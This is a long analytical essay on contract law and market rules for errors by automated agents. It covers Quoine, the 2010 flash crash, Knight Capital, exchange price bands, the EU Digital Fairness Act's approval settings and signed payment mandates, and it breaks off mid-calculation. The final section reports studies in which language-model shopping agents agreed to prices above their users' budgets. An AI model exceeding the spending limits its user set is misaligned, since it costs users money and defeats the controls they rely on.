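Suppose a supplier lists paper at 2,000 cents a box, which is 20 euros. An update makes the wholesale agent read this as 2,000 euros, and it starts sending orders at that price, one box at a time. The supplier's program accepts every order at or above the list price. At ten orders a second, the distributor overpays by 19,800 euros every second. By the time a manager notices after 20 minutes, the total is:

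12,000 orders × 1,980 euros = 23.76 million euros

On the first condition, a court would consider what a reasonable firm in the distributor's position could have expected at the time, not what its managers actually thought. Knowing that software has faults can't be enough to make an error expected, because article 8 would then never apply. The distributor should meet this condition unless it had a specific warning. If a test the week before had shown the agent confusing cents with euros, and the distributor ran it anyway, it could reasonably have expected the error.

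On the second condition, the supplier will probably argue that no reasonable firm has staff checking ten orders a second, so it couldn't be expected to know about the mistake. Accepting this would make article 8 useless in the cases it was written for. UNCITRAL's guide refers to a reasonable person in the same situation, and the sensible reading is that this person has the data the supplier's system had. Anyone who saw a list price of 20 euros next to an order at 2,000 would know that the buyer had made a mistake, so the supplier should lose.

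Under the approach in *Quoine*, the distributor would probably lose most of its money, because the programmer who wrote "accept anything at or above the list price" was unlikely to be planning to exploit confused buyers. The distributor could still argue that its agent malfunctioned and that the error concerned the price itself, much like the error in the hare skins case. If a manager at the supplier noticed the orders after five minutes and let them continue, the last 9,000 might fail for mistake, but the first 3,000, with an overpayment of 5.94 million euros, would probably stand.

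### Strict enforcement, price limits and article 8

A legislature could instead enforce every automated contract, or cancel those whose price is too far from normal. Suppose it chose five times the median price over the past hour as the limit. The three rules give these results for orders between the distributor and its supplier:

| Order | Strict enforcement | Price limit | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
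| One box at 2,000 euros | binding | cancelled | supplier probably can't rely on it |
| One box at 60 euros in a shortage | binding | binding | probably binding |
| One box at 22 euros because of a fault | binding | binding | binding |
| 200 boxes at 20 euros instead of two | binding | binding | depends on the buyer's usual orders |

Strict enforcement gives the distributor the strongest reason to test its agent. If the 20-minute fault has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 237,600 euros a year, and it is worth spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But the supplier has an equally strong incentive to exploit such faults. It could leave extreme quotes in the market all night or switch between cents and euros to confuse buyers' software. Both firms would then spend money competing with each other without producing any more paper.

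A price limit prevents the largest gains from mistakes and is simple enough for software to apply before an order goes through. But anyone seeking to exploit errors would quote just below the limit. At 99 euros a box, the supplier would still gain 948,000 euros from 12,000 mistaken orders. The rule also needs a reliable reference price. An exchange's own prices may be wrong when it is malfunctioning, as Quoine's were, and a second-hand handbag has no hourly median price to compare against. Price limits therefore suit regular trading partners and exchanges, which can adopt them by agreement, and such agreements override article 8.

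Article 8 makes it pointless to exploit an obvious error, because the supplier can't keep the money. It also gives the supplier a reason to compare incoming orders with its own list price, which takes a line or two of code. The supplier can't protect itself by staying ignorant of the error, whereas under *Quoine* a firm may be safer if its programmers never write down who might accept an extreme price.

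The distributor still has good reasons to test. It bears the cost of every error too small for the supplier to recognise, such as paying 22 euros a box instead of 20. It may also have to sue to recover a larger sum, perhaps from a supplier that has already spent it. Article 8 creates the best incentives of the three, provided courts read the second condition as a question about the data.

However, Article 8 sets no deadline for objecting, so a buyer of something with a volatile price could discover an error, wait to see whether the price rose, and object only if it didn't. It also doesn't require the mistaken party to pay for costs the other side ran up before anyone noticed the error, such as sending out lorries.

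Under German law, a party that made an error in its declaration can rescind the contract even if the other side didn't know about the error. It must act without undue delay, and it must compensate the other side for relying on the contract unless that side knew or should have known of the error. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a shop rescind the sale of a laptop for 245 euros because an employee had entered 2,650 and the shop's software had changed the figure. That reasoning may not extend to the wholesale agent, because no employee entered 20 euros for the software to change, and German courts don't usually allow rescission for a miscalculation made while deciding what to offer.

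## Pauses and cancelled trades in securities markets

Stock exchanges have dealt with contracts made at machine speed for longer than any other market. A share trade is a contract of sale that binds both sides once an exchange's computer matches a buy order with a sell order. Courts rarely decide what happens when such trades go wrong. Exchanges and their regulators have written their own rules, which mostly rely on percentages and time limits rather than on what anyone knew.

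### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about European debt. Shortly after 2.30 p.m. they fell more than 5 per cent further in a few minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that most securities stayed within 10 per cent of their 2.40 p.m. price, but others fell to almost nothing. Bids for shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, fell from about 30 dollars to one cent in seven seconds.

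The one-cent bids were "stub quotes". Some dealers had to offer both to buy and to sell at all times, and a dealer who didn't want to trade could meet this duty by quoting an absurd price, similar to B2C2's preset price in *Quoine*. When genuine buyers withdrew, automated sell orders reached the stub quotes and the exchanges' computers matched them.

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, which oversees US brokers, agreed to cancel trades made between 2.40 and 3 p.m. at prices at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* puts the total at 20,761 trades in 326 securities. Sellers, including those who had sold Accenture shares for a cent, did not have to prove that the buyer had recognised a mistake.

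The exchanges picked the 60 per cent cut-off that day. Their rules allowed them to cancel trades that were 3, 5 or 10 per cent off, depending on the share price, but also let them choose a higher threshold. The SEC (2010) later said that the process was not clear enough and had added to the confusion.

The choice mattered a great deal to people who had sold exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets and trade like a single share. The staff counted 11,080 trades in these funds at 60 per cent or more below the 2.40 price, and 21,661 at 10 to 60 per cent below it. The second group, about two in three of these badly priced sales, stood.

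Cancelling a trade can also hurt a firm that made no error. Suppose a share normally costs 30 dollars. During the crash a dealer buys 1,000 shares at 10 dollars and immediately resells them at 13. The purchase price is 67 per cent below normal, so the exchange cancels that trade, but the resale price is only 57 per cent below normal, so the resale stands. The dealer must now deliver 1,000 shares it doesn't have. If it buys them at 30 dollars, it loses 17,000 dollars.

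Four commenters on the SEC's 2010 rule changes wanted exchanges to correct the price of such trades and let them stand. If the purchase price were raised to 12 dollars, the dealer would keep a profit of 1,000 dollars and the original seller would lose less. Courts applying the law of mistake seldom have this option, since they usually either enforce a contract or undo it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

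The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its collapse on 1 August 2012 to a missed software update. A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on.

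The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted those shares, and it never retested the rest. On 1 August the function didn't stop, and it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with 3.5 billion dollars of shares it didn't want, and had sold another 3.15 billion dollars' worth that it didn't own. It lost more than 460 million dollars, or about 170,000 dollars a second.

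Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring program didn't display the limits, raise an alarm or stop any orders. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

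Most of the trades stood. Because the error affected more than 20 stocks, the exchanges' threshold for cancelling trades was 30 per cent, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight would hardly have done better under ordinary contract law, because its main mistake concerned how many shares it traded, and a stranger who sold it 100 shares at close to the usual price had no reason to suspect a mistake.

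A limit on quantity would have worked much better. Knight had set a limit of 2 million dollars on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. The firm's positions grew by an average of almost 2.5 million dollars a second:

(3.5 billion + 3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds = 2.46 million dollars a second

At that pace, a working limit would have stopped the orders within about a second.

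### Price bands and trading pauses

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Starting in 2013, exchanges replaced it with "limit up-limit down", which sets a price band around the average price of the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band extends 5 per cent either way, so if the average is 100 dollars, exchanges must prevent trades below 95 or above 105.

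Sometimes the price really has changed, so if the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange where the company is listed must pause trading. The pause normally lasts five minutes and ends with an auction that matches waiting orders at a single price.

A price band can prevent a contract that would otherwise have to be undone under the law of mistake. It would have blocked the one-cent sales of Accenture without anyone examining a programmer's state of mind. The pause gives people the time to react that the rules on notice and revocation depend on. A trader can use the five minutes to find a fault and withdraw orders that the exchange hasn't matched yet.

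In the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the exchanges that run the scheme saw no need to recalibrate the bands, though they were assessing their own system. The main recent change is overnight trading. Major US exchanges start it on 6 December 2026, mostly for overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Fewer people trade at night, so a single faulty program can move prices further.

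The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out temporary price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., expected to start on the same date. The bands are based on the official closing price and the last sale price as of 7.45 p.m. They usually run from 20 per cent below the lower of the two prices to 20 per cent above the higher. If a share closes at 100 dollars and falls to 90 by 7.45 p.m., it can trade overnight between 72 and 120 dollars.

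A share that hits a limit at night isn't paused automatically. The listing exchange can halt it, but trading then doesn't resume until the night session ends. For a firm whose staff are asleep, a halt of that length is more useful than a five-minute pause.

### Half an hour to complain

Exchanges can still cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but they have cancelled far fewer since 2022, when they largely stopped reviewing trades made within the price bands during regular hours. Nasdaq argued in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) that the bands could be considered better protection because they prevent bad trades. Traders also gain certainty that a trade will not be cancelled.

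The Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) confirms that US share exchanges still share this approach. Its exceptions include securities without bands, trades outside the bands caused by an exchange's own fault, and some cases where the reference price was wrong, such as after a share split. Trades before and after regular hours also remain open to review. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* lists the minimum distance from the reference price:

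| Type of error | Regular hours, if reviewable | Outside regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share price up to 25 dollars | 10% | 20% |
| Over 25 and up to 50 dollars | 5% | 10% |
| Over 50 dollars | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Traders can exploit the jump from 10 to 30 per cent. One comment on the 2010 rules warned that a trader might deliberately cause an error in one more security to push an event into the higher category, so that more of the trader's own trades would stand.

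A trader normally has 30 minutes from the trade to request a review. In *Clearly Erroneous Filing*, Nasdaq promises a decision generally within 30 minutes of the complaint, and by the start of regular trading the next day at the latest. The percentages replace the test for unilateral mistake, and the filing window replaces the duty to give notice within a reasonable time. The window also closes a gap in article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, which sets no deadline, by preventing traders from waiting days to see where the price goes.

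The same deadline can be severe when errors come in quick succession. Suppose the wholesale agent's confusion of cents and euros, which costs 1,980 euros an order, happened under this rule. A manager who noticed after 20 minutes would have ten minutes left to complain about the first order. If the manager noticed after 40 minutes, it would be too late to complain about the 6,000 orders from the first ten minutes, and the distributor would lose 11.88 million euros on them.

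### Limits before an order goes out

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to the market. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. According to the SEC (2013), Knight was the first firm it punished under the rule. The penalty was 12 million dollars, compared with the 460 million Knight had already lost.

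These limits do the work of agency law's rules on authority, because an excessive order never reaches anyone who could rely on it.

Firms may prefer to request cancellations after an error, since controls cost money and block some good orders. Exchanges have treated frequent requests as a warning sign. Markets Media reports that exchanges fined Merrill Lynch $3 million over weak controls after it filed more than 200 requests to cancel erroneous trades.

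In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", an emergency switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. In contract terms, the firm can revoke all its open offers at once. The switch doesn't undo completed trades, so it would have done little about the millions of trades Knight had already made.

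Another part of the regulation fits Knight's case better. After a set number of repeated executions, a trading system must shut itself off without waiting for a person to notice the fault, and it must stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring systems must also raise alerts within five seconds of a problem.

### A delay of 350 microseconds

IEX, a US exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond, partly by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre. Many orders on IEX have prices that follow the best prices on other exchanges. When those prices change, the delay gives IEX time to update these orders before a very fast trader can buy at the old price.

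In *Stevenson v McLean*, a revocation arrived too late to prevent an acceptance. IEX addresses the same problem by delaying the acceptance so that the new price takes effect first.

A paper supplier could copy the idea by holding every acceptance for a second. But IEX changes prices by a published formula. If the supplier could instead use the second to withdraw whenever the market price had risen, the buyer would lose the good deals and still be bound by the bad ones.

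### What open commerce lacks

Members of an exchange accept its rulebook before they trade, and clients of private trading systems do much the same. Under Instinet's *Clearly Erroneous Transaction Policy*, for example, anyone who uses the system accepts the operator's right to change or cancel trades. A household agent that visits a shop for the first time has not agreed to any such procedure, and the courts in *Quoine* refused to apply a cancellation right that users hadn't had enough notice of.

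An exchange also records both sides of a trade on one clock. EU law requires the fastest trading firms to keep their own clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time, and online shops have no comparable duty. A 50-millisecond clock error like the one that confused the distributor's dispute with its supplier would breach that rule.

The lack of a reference price for ordinary goods is harder to fix. Exchanges can cancel trades priced 10 per cent away from the reference price because a share rarely moves that far in five minutes and all shares of the same kind are identical. If the threshold for low-priced shares applied to ordinary goods, the difference in an order for paper at 22 euros instead of 20 would be just large enough to count as an error, although courts would enforce the order under the law of mistake. Shops' prices for the same kettle routinely differ by more than that, and the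 rule would also treat a half-price sale as an error.

Exchanges also have time to cancel a trade before any shares or money change hands, because US share trades normally settle on the next business day. By contrast, half an hour after an online order, a kettle may already be on a van, and a computer-generated room design will have been delivered in full.

Limits on quantity and repetition need much less infrastructure, because a firm can compare an agent's orders with the firm's past orders without a market price or the seller's cooperation. The wholesale agent could stop if it bought more in an hour than the distributor normally sells in a week. This limit would sometimes block a sensible bulk purchase, which a manager could then approve in a minute.

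### Marketplaces and payment networks

A large online marketplace is the closest equivalent to a securities exchange. It runs the system that buyers and sellers use, keeps one set of records and can see what similar goods have sold for. Both sides have accepted its terms. It could pause an order for 200 boxes from a household that usually buys two, or let either side cancel an obvious pricing error until the goods leave the warehouse.

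However, a marketplace usually earns a commission on each sale and may sell its own goods in competition with others, so it would have some reason to cancel the trades that cost it money and keep the rest. It can also often change its terms by notifying its users. US exchanges have less freedom to change their rules. The SEC published the 2010 proposals and received nine comment letters before approving the changes. The dispute over the 60 per cent cut-off shows why the thresholds need to be public before anything goes wrong.

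Competition between marketplaces is another obstacle. All US venues that trade the same shares must enforce the same price bands. If only one marketplace held suspicious orders, sellers who disliked the delays could move to another, and a faulty agent could place its next order there.

Payment networks such as Visa and Mastercard can act across many shops, and merchants accept their rules through their banks. Banks can decline a payment within seconds, and the networks have procedures for returning money after a dispute. But the networks, like a bank's fraud software, can catch a long run of purchases more easily than one order for the wrong goods. Returning a payment also doesn't settle the contract, since the seller can still claim that the buyer owes the price.

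The most workable arrangement would therefore be for payment networks and banks to stop runs of purchases, and for marketplaces to handle errors in price and quantity under published rules. Direct purchases from a small shop would have only the payment networks' and banks' protection, so ordinary contract law would have to deal with errors in price and quantity.

### When a pause starts a rush

Some economists object that a pause can cause the rush it is meant to prevent. If traders expect trading to pause after a 5 per cent fall in prices, those who need to sell have a reason to sell after a 4 per cent fall. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that trading halts can make prices more volatile in this way.

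A trading pause may have worsened a fall in Chinese share prices in January 2016. A new rule paused share trading for 15 minutes after the main index moved by 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January the index hit the first limit soon after the opening, then reached the second within minutes of the restart. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, so the pause may not have caused the whole fall, but the limits were clearly too close together.

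The flash crash offers evidence both for and against pausing trading. At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in a major share-index future for five seconds, and its price then rebounded. On the New York Stock Exchange, trading in some shares slowed down while other exchanges carried on. CFTC and SEC staff reported that some people suspected orders had moved to those exchanges and pushed prices down further, while others thought the slowdown had helped by attracting buyers.

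In online commerce, pausing a whole market is more dangerous than pausing one agent. If a marketplace suspended all paper sales after a sharp price rise, buying agents would learn to order early whenever the price came near the limit, which could turn a mild shortage into a serious one. Pausing one faulty agent gives other buyers no reason to hurry, because they don't know about it.

The agent may still keep ordering after a supplier blocks it, because software often treats a refused order as a technical failure and tries again or goes to the next supplier. If the distributor's usual supplier blocks the wholesale agent after 100 strange orders, the agent may place the next 100 with a competitor a few seconds later. The distributor can prevent this only if the block also applies to the agent's own ordering software or to the account it pays from.

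## Proposals for consent given in advance

Blocking an account stops an agent that has already gone wrong. Several recent proposals would instead have users consent in advance and set limits that the law or the payment system would enforce. To see how the proposals differ, suppose the household agent's user wants a coffee machine for no more than 200 euros.

### Three settings in the Digital Fairness Act

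The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take decisions and actions with legal effects for its user, such as making contracts, without human intervention.

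As Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, this definition doesn't depend on how the EU's AI Act defines an AI system, so it may also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. It covers software even if the user approves every purchase, so it would include OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which both ask for approval at checkout. Being American wouldn't exempt either company, because the Digital Fairness Act applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU.

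Article 26 governs traders that offer such systems to consumers. They must provide settings that are easy to find and understand, and each new user must actively choose one of three levels:

- The agent asks before every contract.
- The agent asks only before certain contracts, which the user defines by criteria such as a maximum price.
- The agent never asks.

The provider must then confirm the choice on a "durable medium", EU law's term for something the user can keep and reread unchanged, such as an e-mail. The user can change the setting at any time. Whenever the agent asks for approval, it must first give the basic facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. Legal 500 adds that users keep all their consumer rights, even at the third level.

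Suppose the user chooses the second level and tells the agent to ask about anything over 100 euros. An e-mail confirms this. Two days later the agent finds a suitable coffee machine for 180 euros and sends the user the price, the shop's name and the other required facts. The user approves, the agent places the order, and the usual 14-day withdrawal period starts when the machine arrives. The agent would buy a 15-euro pack of filters without asking, and at the third level it would buy the machine without asking too.

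Requiring an active choice matters because people tend to keep whatever setting they start with. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that 86 per cent of new employees at an American company joined its pension plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 49 per cent when they had to sign up. Without this rule, a provider that wanted its agents to buy freely could make the third level the default. The act would also stop it from presenting that level as the only real option. Dolejš counts ten manipulative designs among the 62 practices that the act would ban outright, and one of them is making people think they have no alternative to the highlighted choice.

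A maximum price per purchase does not limit total spending, however. An agent that asks only above 100 euros could buy 30 things at 99 euros each and spend 2,970 euros without asking. Users also need a limit on the total, and the final text should require providers to offer one. It would also help if the setting could expire, and Dolejš mentions a time limit as one of the criteria a user might choose.

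If every user must be able to choose among all three levels, a provider whose agent always asks for approval might also have to build one that never does. A consumer protection law shouldn't push OpenAI and Meta into dropping the approval step. The Parliament and the Council could fix this by letting providers leave out the more permissive levels.

### Agents that earn a commission

The third level has an exception. Under article 26(4)(b), if the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the user's approval, whatever setting the user chose. Say the shop pays the agent's provider 4 per cent on each sale, which comes to 7.20 euros on the coffee machine. The agent must disclose the commission and wait for the user's answer. An agent funded by subscriptions instead could buy the same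 machine without waiting for approval.

Legal 500 compares this to a legal agent's duty of loyalty and says it makes autonomy "the privilege of the unconflicted". According to Dolejš, Busch considers the rules on AI agents the most innovative part of the proposal and hopes disclosure will keep the agents from becoming "double agents".

The rule is a good one, but providers may not respond to it as the Commission hopes. Suppose the household agent makes 150 purchases a year at an average of 45 euros. At 4 per cent, the commissions come to:

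150 × 45 × 0.04 = 270 euros a year

A subscription at 10 euros a month brings in only 120 euros a year. Unless the disclosures drive users away, the provider would earn more by keeping the commissions and sending 150 disclosures a year, most of which the user would approve without reading. A user who had asked for full autonomy would find them particularly annoying and might blame the law.

Payments for individual sales are also the easiest conflict to find. A provider might instead favour shops that buy its advertising or cloud services. The words "any conflict of interest" seem broad enough to cover this, but to prove such a conflict, an authority would probably have to compare thousands of the agent's choices with those of a neutral agent. A shop obviously has an interest in selling its own goods, so on a literal reading its own assistant could never buy anything without asking.

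### When both sides are automated

Article 27 relaxes the duties to provide information when both the buyer and the seller use automated systems. This should help sellers that can't display facts prominently in a data message. If the user has chosen to approve the purchase, the agent has to pass on the main facts anyway, which moves much of the job of informing the user from the seller to the agent's provider.

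At the third level, the user might not see the information until after the purchase. That is tolerable for a coffee machine, which the user can return, but less so for nonreturnable purchases such as hotel rooms on fixed dates. A sensible user would ask to approve those first. Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, so a loan to pay for the machine would fall outside its three levels.

### Progress and reactions

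The proposal is still at an early stage, and the Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls short for a law that requires so much redesign. The Science Media Center Germany expects the whole act to apply by 2030 (*Digitalregeln*, 2026, by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues).

A breach of article 26 would be an unfair commercial practice in itself, so an authority wouldn't have to show that the provider had misled anyone. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. In cases that national authorities handle together, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned.

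Busch calls the act the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years and thinks the rules on shopping agents are especially important. He is hardly neutral about them, since the Commission's impact assessment cites his work. He does criticise the provision on free trials, which also matters for agents. A free trial could become a paid subscription only if the consumer expressly confirmed this at the end, but trials that cost a token amount, such as one euro, would be exempt. The household agent could therefore sign up for a one-euro trial, well below any threshold its user is likely to set, and the trial could become a subscription at 30 euros a month without express confirmation.

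Consumer groups are broadly in favour. The European consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal for introducing clearer guardrails, in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, published on the eve of the proposal. In March, BEUC had asked for clearer rules on contracts made by AI in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), partly because such systems can act unexpectedly. The three settings meet only part of that request, because they determine when an agent has to ask the user. They don't determine who pays for an order that nobody could have expected when the user has told the agent never to ask.

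Other academics are more reserved. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they use AI agents. They published their assessment within hours of the proposal, so it is preliminary.

### The European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute published its own non-binding model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. Busch helped write them, so it isn't surprising that they overlap with article 26, but there are also differences.

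The institute's contract-law rules attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, so the shop knows who its customer is. The Digital Fairness Act instead regulates the provider. The directive it would replace expressly leaves the formation and validity of contracts to other laws, and if the act does the same, a skipped approval wouldn't automatically cancel the sale. If a fault made the agent order the 180-euro machine without asking, the provider would have broken article 26 and might have to compensate the user, but the shop did nothing wrong and could probably still enforce the contract. The user would have to rely on the 14-day right to withdraw.

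Under the institute's rules, consumers must be able to adjust the assistant's settings, switch it off, and prevent it from making a contract. This last power is weaker than a requirement of approval. If the agent announces that it will order the coffee machine at six o'clock and the user doesn't see the message, the order goes ahead. Under the first setting in article 26, the agent doesn't order the machine if the user stays silent. The power to prevent a contract is also useless without a minimum delay, because an agent could technically provide it by giving the user a tenth of a second to object.

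The institute asks for disclosure of conflicts of interest, whereas the Commission also wants approval. The institute's approach interrupts the user less often, but an agent with full autonomy could disclose a commission in a message that the user reads a week later.

Article 26 places duties on the agent's provider and does not address the institute's earlier objection to sellers that obstruct consumers' software. A user may set every limit carefully and still find that the shop selling the best coffee machine won't deal with software.

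### Spending limits that carry a signature

Payment companies have focused on how to prove advance consent. In September 2025, Google and more than 60 partners announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which records the user's permission in signed files called mandates.

A digital signature uses two matching keys. The user's phone keeps one secret and uses it to compute a signature from the text of the mandate. Anyone can check the signature with the other key, which is public. If somebody changes "200 euros" to "900 euros" in the mandate, the check fails. A valid signature shows that it was made with the user's key from exactly this text, but not that the user read it.

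In the original version of the protocol, what the user signs depends on whether they are there at the end. If they are, the user signs a cart mandate listing the exact goods and price. If they aren't, the user signs an intent mandate beforehand, which sets out the conditions for the purchase. The coffee machine could go like this:

1. The user signs an intent mandate for one coffee machine, at no more than 200 euros, from a seller that accepts returns, by Sunday evening.
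2. The agent compares shops and picks a machine for 180 euros.
3. The shop signs a list of the goods and the price, so it can't change them later.
4. The agent completes the cart on the user's behalf, relying on the intent mandate.
5. The bank receives a payment mandate, which tells it that an AI agent took part and that the user wasn't present.
6. The bank approves the payment, or asks the user to confirm it first.

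If the user later disputes the payment, everyone can compare the order with the mandate, which is much better evidence than a chat history on the provider's servers. The mandate can also count against a user who signed one for "a coffee machine" and dislikes the machine that arrived, because it proves that they authorised the purchase.

Software can check a price, a date or a list of permitted shops with little room for argument, but no bank can check whether a machine is "quiet" or "good value". The signed text therefore protects the user best where a simple spending limit would also have worked.

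The mandate also has to reach the right company. If the shop sees that the user will pay up to 200 euros, it has a reason to quote 199. If only the bank sees the limit, the shop can't use it to raise the price, but it also can't tell when an order exceeds the limit. The best arrangement is to show the shop what the user wants and the bank how much the user will spend.

Speed also makes it possible for an agent to use the same mandate twice. Suppose a faulty agent presents it to two shops 50 milliseconds apart, for coffee machines at 180 and 170 euros. Each shop checks the price, finds it below 200 and accepts, so the user now owes 350 euros for two machines. Neither shop can prevent this because neither knows about the other. The bank can stop the second payment if it counts the first against the mandate before considering the second.

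The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched in the same month, builds the limit into the means of payment. Instead of a card number, the shop gets a token that works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. A 200-euro token can't pay for a 450-euro machine, no matter what the agent has misunderstood. But if the agent can request a larger token without going back to the user, it can make the same mistake when it requests the token.

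### Compliance by protocol

Busch proposes "compliance by protocol", which would use the same kind of technology to build consumer law into the shared standards for agent purchases. In his earlier paper, he called for standard interfaces for buying, cancelling and withdrawing, with confirmation and consent built in, according to *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*. MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) adds that he was worried both about consumers and about legal certainty for companies whose business depends on agents.

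For the coffee machine, the shop's reply to the agent would have to include the total price, the seller's address, the delivery date and the right to withdraw. The agent's order would need a field acknowledging the duty to pay and citing the user's permission. The agent's software would reject an offer that left out the right to withdraw, and the shop's server would reject an order that left out the acknowledgement. The user could find every required fact in the stored messages, even if nobody had looked at them during the purchase.

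European card payments already work a little like this. If a bank doesn't receive the two proofs of identity that EU law usually requires, it can refuse the payment with a code that prompts the shop's software to try again with an identity check. Shops adopted the procedure because their payments failed without it, so it spread to more shops than a consumer authority could have visited.

The card system has an advantage, though, because the bank can judge for itself whether the customer has passed the check. A field marked "acknowledged" proves only that a program filled it in, which takes a fraction of a millisecond. The field is evidence of consent only if it points to a decision the user made, such as a signed mandate or a setting under article 26. Compliance by protocol is therefore best understood as a way to carry the user's consent to the shop, with one of the other schemes still needed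 to obtain it.

Google, OpenAI and the payment companies control the leading protocol standards, and they have little reason to make it quick to withdraw from a purchase or easy to see a commission. EU standards bodies could write the mandatory parts, but that usually takes years, and the companies would keep changing everything around those parts in the meantime. The protocol also wouldn't cover agents that browse ordinary web pages.

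### Whether people can set useful limits

All these schemes depend on users knowing beforehand what they want to permit. The limits users set may be much less precise than they look. As PYMNTS points out, a person who tells an agent to book a holiday for less than 3,000 dollars has approved a budget but not all the choices within it. The agent could spend 2,900 dollars on a hotel next to a motorway.

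Article 26 also places the decision at first use, when people know least about the agent and are most eager to start. Research on smartphone apps is discouraging here. In a 2012 study of Android users by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only 17 per cent paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it, and 3 per cent correctly answered all the questions about what those permissions meant. People may pay more attention when money is at stake than when an app requests access to their contacts. Even so, providers should ask again after a month and show the user what the agent has bought so far.

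The thresholds that providers suggest will also influence the ones users set. In a 2021 trial, Britain's Behavioural Insights Team found that online gamblers set themselves much lower deposit limits when the menu didn't offer very high amounts. If a provider suggests that its agent ask for approval above 500 euros, users will probably set higher thresholds than if the box were empty, even though the provider hides nothing and breaks no rule on manipulative design.

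Rough limits can still do a lot of good. Suppose the household agent's 150 purchases a year consist of 120 small ones averaging 25 euros, 25 medium ones averaging 100 euros and five large ones averaging 250. Suppose also that 4 per cent of each kind are mistakes. The threshold then determines how many questions the user gets and how much money goes on mistakes without any question:

| The agent asks about | Questions a year | Cost of mistakes it doesn't ask about |
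|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 270 euros |
| Large purchases | 5 | 220 euros |
| Medium and large purchases | 30 | 120 euros |
| Everything | 150 | 0 euros |

The first 30 questions cover 150 euros of mistakes, or five euros each. The next 120 cover only 120 euros, and few people would want to answer a question to save one euro. The user can also return many of the wrong goods. For most households, the second level in article 26 therefore looks like the best choice, and even a badly judged threshold would be better than either extreme. A user with very little money in the bank might reasonably disagree, because a mistaken 40-euro order could leave too little for the rent.

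### Whether agents keep to the limits

A spending limit does little if the agent ignores it. The most direct evidence that agents do so comes from *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which Shenzhe Zhu, Jiao Sun and colleagues had language models negotiate with each other over real products, including cars and electronics. They gave each buyer a budget, which they varied. Some buyers agreed to prices above their budget. Others stayed within a generous budget but paid more than the normal retail price, which a check against the budget would not have caught.

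These models are now old, and newer ones are better at following simple instructions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues gave shopping agents a mock online store and varied the products' prices, ratings and positions. Agents improved over time at tasks with one clearly best product, but they still favoured products in certain places on the page, and those places differed between models. An agent can therefore stay within a 200-euro limit and still choose a coffee machine because of where it appeared.

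Even rare failures add up over a year of shopping. If an agent breaks its limit in one purchase out of 100, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 150 purchases is:

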